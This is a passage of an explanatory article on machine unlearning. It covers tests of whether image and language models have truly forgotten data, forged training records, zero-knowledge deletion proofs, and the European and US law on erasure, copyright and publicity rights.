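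Training the comparison models is too expensive for a large generator. The result can also mislead the painter, because the model may have a low error on her canvas after training on a student's close copy or a visitor's photograph of it.

Some methods pass strong membership tests. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a new method removed a random tenth of a collection of small photographs from a classifier, and strong tests then did no better than guessing. Removing a whole category was harder. The thesis found that earlier methods focused on the probability of the forgotten category and neglected the others. For example, a classifier retrained without any cats might call most cats dogs, while one that has only learned to avoid the answer "cat" may spread its answers differently. A new test based on the most similar categories revealed this problem in existing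 methods, which had passed the usual tests. On one dataset, the thesis's remedy left a gap to a retrained model that was 46% smaller than the best earlier method's.

A painter's life's work is more like a category than a random tenth of the data, so a company that reports success at removing random examples has not shown that it can remove her.

### Hidden or destroyed

An image generator produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters. So when a generator edited to remove Van Gogh produces some other picture in place of a Van Gogh, that picture doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to produce one or has only been directed away from it.

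Besides searching for artificial inputs and covering part of *Starry Night*, Lu and colleagues tried two other ways to bring back what their seven edits had erased. They made each edited model finish a picture the original model had begun, and they added extra noise during generation, which can move it further from its usual path. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the target. The last column covers things the edits should not have affected.

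| Method | Name in the prompt | Artificial input | Picture begun by the original | Extra noise | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
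| *Unified Concept Editing* | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

All seven edits look about equally effective when the only test is typing the name, but they differ on the other tests. The last four methods seem mostly to hide the target, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. The methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated things.

No single test was enough to confirm that a model had forgotten something. Models edited with STEREO resisted artificial inputs well, but did much less well when given part of a picture to complete. In a few cases, extra noise brought back a church that stronger searches had failed to recover, even from models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO.

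Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated in place of the target. After gradient ascent or Task Vector, a model often produced the same replacement each time, as one might expect if the prompt still steers it toward the target but it can no longer generate it. The two versions of ESD produced more varied images. The researchers treat this only as supporting evidence, since a model that avoids the target can also produce a consistent replacement.

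The recovery tests also have a weakness: searching for an artificial input may teach the model the target instead of finding it there. Ren and colleagues trained a generator on photographs and almost no art, and it then learned to imitate painters from a few dozen pictures. To tell the difference, testers would have to run the same search on a model trained without the target, but Lu and colleagues had only the unedited original for comparison.

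Gradient ascent looks best in this table but failed the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, and their results need not conflict. Gradient ascent trains a model in reverse, which pushes it away from the target and leaves it different from a model that never saw the target.

### Facts that return under ordinary training

Companies keep training their models, so a model that passes every test at release may fail later. Relearning tests check for this by training the model a little further and measuring how much of the forgotten material comes back. The further training can use unrelated or harmless data.

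*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links such as "Warsaw, capital of, Poland". The models tested represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use these lists to rank possible answers. The researchers deleted a tenth of the facts with several unlearning methods, then continued training on other true facts.

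A retrained model can recover some deleted facts too, by working them out from the rest of the graph. So they gave a retrained model the same further training and counted only the excess:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model's score − rise in the retrained model's score

The score is higher when a model ranks the deleted facts nearer the top. The table gives the leakage as a share of what retraining would have removed. Of 48 versions of further training, it shows the one that brought back the most. One graph comes from Freebase and the other from Wikidata, both public databases.

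| Unlearning method | Freebase graph | Wikidata graph |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroFisher | 129.0% | 64.5% |
| GraphDPO | 76.1% | 31.3% |
| The researchers' own method | 37.5% | 12.8% |

On the Freebase graph, ZeroFisher's model regained more knowledge of the deleted facts than retraining would have removed. At release, GraphDPO's model ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did, so an inspector testing it then would probably have passed it.

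The facts return because they share numbers with other facts. If a company deletes the politician's address by changing the numbers that represent her, the model also becomes less accurate about her party and constituency. The next round of training repairs those facts by changing the numbers back, which also restores the address. The researchers' method predicts this repair and chooses changes that the repair is less likely to undo, which reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

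These models are much simpler than a chatbot, but Fazel and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgotten material also returned in language and image models after harmless training. In one of those studies, a language model retrained without facts about invented authors regained none of them. Relearning is therefore a useful test of whether a model has forgotten the politician. If her address comes back after training on unrelated text, the weights almost certainly still held it.

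### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

All these tests look for signs that the person is still there. The company might prefer to give the painter positive proof that she is gone, but the new weights aren't enough. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a given record can produce the same weights as training without it.

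Training adjusts the weights by the average push from a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. If three pictures push a weight by 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. Three others that push it by 3, 5 and 7 have the same effect. Without changing the model, a company could therefore edit its training record, replacing each batch that contains the painter's work with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect, and present the result as the history of a model that was never trained on her work. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

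Larger batches make it easier. If the pushes of single examples have variance σ² around an average μ, the average of b randomly chosen examples has variance σ²/b. The chance that a batch misses μ by t or more is therefore limited:

P(|batch average − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (b × t²)

As the batch size b grows, almost every batch changes the weights in nearly the same way, so a substitute is easy to find. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers replaced batches of 1,000 examples with substitutes. The weights after the substitute step differed from the recorded ones by about one millionth. When they could choose substitutes from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, the difference was still below one ten-thousandth.

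Thudi and colleagues also prove that similar datasets can substitute for each other. The painter's imitators could therefore make forging easier, because a student's picture that changes the weights in almost the same way as one of hers is a natural replacement for it.

The practical threat is less certain. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a forger has to pass off the small remaining differences as ordinary variation between computers. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes later findings that forged batches usually leave larger differences than such variation does, so a careful inspector might catch them. But the inspector would need a record of the training, because these differences can't be found from the final weights alone.

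### Logs, audits and cryptographic proofs

Proof of deletion therefore has to concern the procedure, as it did with sharded retraining. The simplest kind is a training log that records the batches and includes copies of the weights saved along the way. An inspector can repeat selected steps and check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. This shows that the history is plausible and would expose a carelessly invented one. But the company has the original log, so to fake a deletion it needs to alter only the steps that involve the painter.

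An outside auditor with access to the company's computers can go further, by searching the training data for the painter's works and watching the retraining. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, notes that users or authorities often leave this job to an independent third party. The auditor still has to recognize her works among billions of images, and could also miss an old copy of the model elsewhere in the company.

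The painter could prepare her own check by hiding marks in her pictures before she posts them. If a model still reacts to the marks after the company says it has removed her, it has probably kept something from her pictures. She would have to plan ahead, though, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest company can get around such checks.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets someone prove they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In principle, a company could use one to prove that it trained its model on a committed list of files that leaves out the painter's, while keeping the list and the weights secret. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that is also designed to resist the known forging methods.

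The main obstacle to proving that a company removed a person's data from a model is the amount of computation required. *ZK-APEX* (2025) judges proofs of full retraining impractical and instead proposes proofs for an approximate method that needs less computation, in smaller, personalized models. These proofs show only that the company ran the approximate method correctly, and the method itself may leave traces of the person.

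Thudi and colleagues point out that a proof can establish which data a company used in a calculation, but the company might have chosen that data to reproduce the old weights. To rule this out, the checker would also need to know where the data came from. A proof that one file wasn't used also doesn't rule out the use of a cropped or rescanned copy of the same painting.

### Edited weights reveal the artist's name

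An edit can be easy to detect, even though deletion is hard to prove. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of image generators before and after concept erasure and tried to work out whom or what the edit had targeted. Their program needs the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate names, but not the erasure method or the number of names erased. It finishes in seconds without generating a picture.

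The program can find an erased name because the edit changes how the weights respond to that name more than to most others. It looks for the name that best explains the difference between the two sets of weights, then the name that best explains the remaining difference, and so on. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

For artists' styles, the program identified the exact set of erased names every time in all but one setting. The settings covered three families of image generator and more than a dozen editing methods. The exception was ESD with ten styles erased at once, where the program was right 92% of the time. With *Unified Concept Editing*, it was right every time, even with twenty styles.

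Comparing pictures works much less well. In a test with objects instead of artists, Deng and colleagues compared pictures from before and after *Unified Concept Editing* for each of 1,000 names. Even with the number of missing objects supplied, this simpler comparison found 92% of the targets when there was one and only 36.6% when there were five, while their own program found all of them. Erasure also damages neighboring concepts, so it is hard to tell from pictures alone which losses the company intended.

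The researchers left faces out because the editing methods they tried also damaged other content, so the results may not apply to the politician. The search can also find only names on its list, which protects an obscure painter from a general search but not from someone who already suspects that she asked to be forgotten and adds her name.

### Proof and privacy

A painter could use such a program to check that the company had edited the model for her, but not whether the edit had worked. Anyone else with the weights from before and after the edit could run the same check and learn that she had requested it.

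This would hardly matter to Rutkowski, who complained in public, but other people have more to lose. If a company erases a private person from a published model, the edit reveals that the person wanted to be removed, and anyone with the original model may still be able to generate pictures of them. Retraining can also expose people, and in the worst case, deleting the politician's medical record could help someone recover it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite studies in which researchers compared a model before and after unlearning to infer which examples had been removed, or even to reconstruct them.

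The checks can require the company to keep what it promised to delete. A tester needs a picture to run a membership test on it, and needs to know the politician's address to confirm that a chatbot no longer gives it. The person concerned could keep the test material herself and give it only to an auditor she trusts, but then she has to share it with one more organization.

Handling many removal requests together hides each person a little, but in tests by Deng and colleagues, removing twenty artists at once did not hide any of them. A company can prevent comparisons between the original and edited models by keeping its weights secret, but then outsiders can't check its work. If it has already published the original model, anyone can compare it with every edited version published later. A zero-knowledge proof would let someone check the removal without seeing the data or the weights, but it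 can't prevent comparisons once the company publishes both sets of weights.

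## What the law lets a person demand

No law gives people a general right to make an AI model forget them, so they have to rely on laws that each cover part of the problem. European privacy law covers information about living people, and copyright covers an artist's works. In the United States, some state laws give people control over commercial uses of their name, face and voice. These laws mostly don't cover a person's style.

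### Google Spain and Article 17

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. A Google search for his name still led to the notices more than a decade later, though the matter had long been settled. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* in May 2014 that he could require Google to remove such links from the results for his name.

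The newspaper kept its pages, and Google could still show them to someone who searched for the auction. So the "right to be forgotten" began as a kind of suppression that cut the link between a name and some information but left the information in place. The court made an exception for people in public life, because the public may have a stronger interest in finding information about them.

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turned this into a broader right to have an organization delete personal data. It isn't absolute. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, brings together Europe's privacy regulators, and the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) lists six grounds for a request:

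- The organization no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organization has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to the use of the data.
- The organization used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires deletion.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

AI companies seldom ask for consent before collecting text and pictures from the web. They usually claim a "legitimate interest" in using this material, which lets a person object for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The politician could also argue that the company used her health data unlawfully, because the GDPR requires a special justification for using sensitive information.

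An organization can refuse a request for any of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving or research, and legal claims. The exception for free expression protects a newspaper that reports how a politician voted. It is less clear how far an AI company can rely on this exception for sentences its model generates.

The GDPR also applies only to living people, although EU countries can make their own rules for the dead. Nobody can use Article 17 to remove Van Gogh from an image generator, and Carl Sagan's family couldn't have used it against Grammarly.

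### Do the weights contain personal data?

The right to erasure covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A training file that contains the politician's name and address clearly qualifies. If the model's weights don't qualify, she can make the company delete the file but can't make it change the model.

In July 2024 the privacy regulator of the German city-state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks names and sentences into tokens and learns only how tokens relate to each other, so the tokens carry no information about any individual. On this view, people can demand access, correction or deletion for what a chatbot takes in and produces, but not for the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully.

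The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract the data from the model directly or to obtain it, even by accident, by asking the model questions. Regulators have to judge each model separately and consider every method anyone is reasonably likely to use. As Grasshoff and colleagues point out, the EDPB warned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

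The Board's position fits the technical evidence better. Individual tokens carry no personal information, but in the right order they can spell out an address, just as letters can. The Harry Potter extraction showed that a model can produce the tokens of nearly a whole book in the right order. The Hamburg paper is still a useful reminder that an answer about a person doesn't prove the model stored that information, since a model can also guess or invent.

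Neither document binds a court. But the Board's opinion speaks for regulators across Europe, and the Hamburg paper for only one.

### The French guidance

The French regulator gives the most detailed instructions for handling a request. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) follows the Board's opinion and treats large language models as generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. It recommends that a company tell the applicant whether it is applying her request to the training data, the model or both.

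The first difficulty is finding her data. The company can ask for the addresses of web pages that mention her, or for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. CNIL also recommends that developers of generative AI have their own procedure for querying the model about an applicant. If the results neither confirm nor rule out memorization, the company should tell her that the model may have memorized her data. CNIL's recommendations go further than OpenAI's procedure, which requires her to supply links to chats where the information appeared.

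If the company still has the training data, CNIL's preferred remedy is to delete her data and retrain the model. The company can retrain periodically to deal with many requests at once. The GDPR normally gives it one month to respond, which can be extended by two more, and it can use filters until the next version is ready. It then has to give its customers the new version, if necessary with a contract that requires them to use only an up-to-date one. CNIL also suggests encouraging people who have older versions to delete or replace them.

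When retraining would be disproportionate, the company can rely on filters alone, provided it shows that they are effective and that users can't get around them. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out almost every filter described so far, including OpenAI's.

CNIL prefers general rules to a "blacklist" of people who have asked for removal. Software could detect names and other personal details in a model's output and replace them wherever the system isn't meant to provide personal information. A rule against giving out anyone's home address would protect the politician without putting her on a list, and would avoid the kind of trouble ChatGPT's block caused for everyone called David Mayer. If a company needs a blacklist, it should keep the list secure and check that the filter doesn't reveal who is on it.

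How much a company has to do depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm it could cause, and what the remedy would cost in money, computing, staff and energy. CNIL gives two contrasting examples:

- A public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that draws on many public sources and correctly informs users about public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse.
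- An insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim. The company must in principle offer a solution, even though the person didn't object to being in the training data.

The politician would therefore do better to ask the company to remove her address and health information than to ask it to remove everything about her. The first example depends on accurate information about her public role, so it wouldn't justify leaving a false diagnosis in the model. CNIL mentions false accusations of crime as a reason for objecting.

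The guidance prefers retraining, but a company that can't identify people in its training data doesn't have to keep that data just so that it can retrain later. Once the data is deleted, that remedy is no longer available. A company may also be able to refuse a request by showing that it can't identify the applicant within the model, though it should let her provide more information first. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this rule would create a dangerous loophole.

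### Can a person insist on retraining?

Grasshoff and colleagues quote Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 of the GDPR provides a legal basis for demanding full retraining because no other unlearning method has a proven guarantee. That premise is slightly too strong, since sharded retraining has the same guarantee and a few newer methods have weaker ones. But none of these is a practical substitute for fully retraining a large chatbot or image generator.

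The wording of Article 17 gives them some support, since none of its five exceptions mentions cost. If the company used the politician's health data unlawfully, the text does not seem to let it keep the data merely because deletion is expensive. If she relies on an objection instead, the law already requires weighing her reasons against the company's, which leaves more room to consider cost. CNIL answers that the GDPR also has to respect a company's freedom to conduct a business. No court seems to have chosen between these views.

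The disagreement may matter most for finished models that companies don't plan to replace. Big AI companies train new models regularly, and leaving one person's files out of the next training run costs far less than repeating the last one. If the person can identify the files, a demand to leave them out of the next model and use a filter in the meantime would be hard to dismiss as disproportionate.

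### Enforcement so far

In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organizations handle erasure requests, and 764 organizations answered their questionnaire. In its report, the EDPB rated overall compliance as "average" and identified seven recurring problems, including missing procedures, misuse of the exceptions and personal data left in backups. Some organizations anonymized data ineffectively instead of deleting it. Organizations that have trouble deleting records from backups are unlikely to do better at removing personal data from a neural network.

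Even the procedure for removing links from search engines is still changing. D'Enrico (2026) reports in *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura* that a court in Milan has required Google to let applicants submit supporting documents and to give clear reasons when it refuses a removal.

The clearest test for a chatbot is the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. In Norway, noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him under the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, rather than under Article 17. noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. So even if he wins, the outcome may do little to clarify whether a company has to remove a person's data from the weights.

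The regulators first had to settle which of them was responsible for the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, but the complaint argued that the Dublin office had no real control over the model, so Norway's regulator could act against the American company directly. By the end of June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission had nevertheless taken the lead. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

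The same rule decided the case over a 15-million-euro fine that Italy's regulator, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. The Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of those findings.

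OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, and the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's subsidiary on 15 February. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing breaches. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. The opinion deals "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the court inferred from that word that it also covers breaches that had ended. On that reading, the Garante should have handed over the whole case nine months before it issued the fine.

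Lawyers disagree about what happens next. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to pass to Ireland. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland has any power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If they are right, a company could escape punishment for breaches at launch by opening an office before a regulator finishes its case.

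The Garante could have appealed, but it is unclear whether it did. It has taken the decision off its website, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a notice on the site, describes the removal as temporary. In July 2026, in another case that wasn't about erasure, the Garante fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI 158,000 euros for problems including poor privacy information and weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

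Regulators have had more success before training than after. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a temporary ban on ChatGPT by Italy's Garante in 2023 led OpenAI to introduce a training opt-out within weeks. In 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta delayed its own training on public posts for nearly a year and resumed with better ways for people to object. These measures avoid the need to remove a person from the weights, but they don't help anyone whose data has already been used in training.

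### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, one change would have narrowed the definition of personal data for organizations that can't identify the people concerned. Another would have expressly allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions.

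One of those conditions, an unconditional right to object, would have helped all three of our applicants. The politician wouldn't have had to give reasons specific to her situation. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, removed this right in its compromise text of May 2026. The Council also took the new definition and the rule on legitimate interest out of the binding articles and moved parts of them into the explanatory text. Barczentewicz writes for a research center that supported most of the Commission's changes, but his account of the lost right counts against AI companies as well as regulators.

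The Council kept a rule that would require companies to erase sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident, once they identify it. If erasure were impossible or manifestly disproportionate, for instance because a model had memorized the data, the company would have to protect it from further use, inference and disclosure. In that case, the company would have to suppress the politician's health information instead of removing it. It would also have to guard against the model inferring that information, which simple filters for known facts tend to miss.

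None of this was law as of June 2026. The Council had yet to settle its position, and the Parliament also has to agree.

### Could a style be personal data?

The painter might try to use privacy law to get what copyright doesn't give her. Her best precedent is *Nowak*, a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court decided that his written answers were his personal data. It reasoned that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Exam answers reflect a candidate's knowledge and way of thinking, and a handwritten script also shows the candidate's handwriting.

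A painting reflects its maker's choices at least as much as an exam script does. By this reasoning, a training image of her canvas captioned with her name is probably personal data. The model's association between her name and a way of painting may also be personal data, since it is information about how an identifiable person works.

The argument is much weaker for a painter's style without her name. The information has to relate to an identifiable person, and a style she shares with students and imitators may not single her out. A painter with a very distinctive style would have a better case than a typical member of a movement.

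*Nowak* also creates a difficulty for her, because the court treated the examiner's comments as personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. A student's picture in her style may likewise relate to both of them, and the student has a right to artistic expression. The court also limited the candidate's control of the script by ruling that he couldn't use his right to correct personal data to change his wrong answers.

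A court could therefore accept that a style is personal data and still refuse to order its erasure. It might more easily order a company to stop connecting her name to the style, which would resemble the remedy in *Google Spain*. No court seems to have considered the question.

### Why copyright stops at the work

Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or the methods behind it. The US Copyright Act states this explicitly, and European law makes a similar distinction. If copyright also protected style, Rembrandt's pupils would have needed his permission to paint in the style they learned from him.

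The boundary is less clear in practice. In 1987 a New York court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed the copyright in Saul Steinberg's New Yorker cover showing a view of the world from Manhattan. The judge counted style as one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also copied details of the drawing, such as its buildings and layout. The case for infringement would have been weaker if the poster had shown a new scene in Steinberg's style.

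AI companies now rely on this limit. The photo company EVOX sued Stability AI and others in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures of cars. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has not ruled yet.

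In 2024 the US Copyright Office took artists' concerns about style seriously but recommended that a new federal law on digital replicas not cover it for now. European copyright law lets artists opt out of some data mining in advance, with a notice that computers can read. Opting out may keep the painter's own pictures out of a future model, but it gives her no say over her students' pictures.

### Whether a model contains copies

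If a model contains a copy of a work, the work's owner has a claim against the model as well as its outputs. Two European courts reached different results within a week of each other in November 2025.

| | London, 4 November | Munich, 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Getty Images | GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters |
| Model | Stable Diffusion | OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Works | Photographs | Nine German song lyrics |
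| Finding on the weights | They don't store the works | They contain copies of the lyrics |

In the Munich case, simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. The court saw this as evidence that the model had memorized them, and ruled that memorization counts as copying even though the lyrics exist only as patterns in the weights. The EU's exception for data mining didn't apply, because it covers copying for analysis, not permanently storing a work in a model. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

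In the London case, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but only if it has contained a copy at some point. Getty argued that the copying during training was enough, whether or not the finished model stored any of its pictures. The judge rejected this, though she later allowed Getty to appeal.

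The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA had shown that the model could reproduce particular works, while Getty didn't base its claim on Stable Diffusion containing particular photographs. Stable Diffusion can produce near-copies of some training images, so a court that followed the Munich ruling could find that the weights contain copies of those images but not of the others.

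The novelist would benefit most from that approach. If researchers can extract long passages of his book from a model, he has a claim over the weights, even if the company blocks those passages in its chatbot. The painter may have such a claim for one or two paintings that people have photographed hundreds of times, but probably not for the rest.

The Munich court granted GEMA an injunction and damages, and ordered OpenAI to disclose how it had used the lyrics. It rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. An order to stop using unlicensed copies does not require a model to forget them, because the company can comply by buying a license.

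### The artists' case in California

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against makers of image generators, with Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz in January 2023. Greg Rutkowski joined later. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The original complaint objected to pictures generated "in the style" of the artists, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick largely granted Stability's request to dismiss the complaint but let the artists revise their claims.

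In August 2024, the judge let much of the artists' revised complaint proceed. The artists argue, among other things, that distributing Stable Diffusion amounts to distributing their works. According to the law journal JIPEL, the judge noted that this depends on whether the works exist in some form inside the model, and he left that question for a later stage. An American court may therefore have to decide a question on which courts in Munich and London disagreed.

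The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. They say Midjourney implied their endorsement by publishing a list of thousands of artists whose styles it could imitate. They also claim that their recurring visual elements and techniques are "trade dress," a distinctive appearance by which buyers recognize who made something. Of all their claims, this one comes closest to protecting style itself. To win it, they would have to show that people associate that appearance with them and are likely to be confused, which would be much harder for an obscure painter than for Rutkowski.

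In an order of 28 September 2026, Orrick set a hearing for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), which links to the order. The hearing will cover whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether either side should win without a trial. He has set no trial date, but wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

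### Names, faces and voices in the United States

Many American states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. California's law covers the use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products, or to advertise or sell things. It makes exceptions for news, public affairs and political campaigns, so the politician couldn't use it against a chatbot that discusses her record.

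The artists in *Andersen* initially made this kind of claim too. *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit*, by Dunning and Harris, whose firm represents Midjourney, reports that the judge found the artists hadn't adequately alleged that the companies used their names to sell image generators. A user typing a painter's name into a prompt is different from a company using that name in advertising. Grammarly's "Expert Review" is closer to what these laws cover, because the company itself put real writers' names on its product.

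The law comes closest to protecting style when it protects voices. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her in a commercial. The agency had permission to use the song, but the court held that companies can't deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. But a voice identifies a person much as a face does, and the ruling didn't give singers control over a way of singing.

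Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further by making people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. An add-on file that only puts a celebrity's face into pictures might qualify, but a general image generator probably wouldn't. An add-on that imitates a painter's style probably wouldn't either, because a style isn't a likeness.

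### California's law on personal information in AI systems

California has settled the question that divided Hamburg's regulator and the EDPB. Since January 2025, its consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A company therefore can't reject a deletion request merely because the information is in a model's weights.

The right is still narrow. It covers information that a business collected from the person who asks, and it excludes most information that is lawfully public. The politician has a good claim if she told a chatbot about her health and the company trained a model on the conversation, but a much weaker one if the company scraped the same information from a news site. The law doesn't specify how to delete something from a model, and regulators have no standard test for whether a company has done it.

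### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators can sometimes demand more than the person concerned can. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the company to delete the models as well as the photos. A year later, the Commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms it had built with children's data collected without their parents' permission.

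Such an order completely removes the influence of a person's data from that company's systems, along with the influence of everyone else's. Nobody has to find the person in the weights or prove that an edit worked. But the Commission acted on behalf of consumers in general, and a single customer couldn't have demanded the deletion of the models. These were also specialized systems, and destroying a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use would be far more drastic.

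European regulators have a similar power on paper. Under Opinion 28/2024, they can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data concerned or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate. Neither kind of order can recall weights the company has already published.

American copyright law also lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of equipment used to make them, and The New York Times has asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed on this basis. So far, writers have mostly received money. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to destroy or retrain any model.
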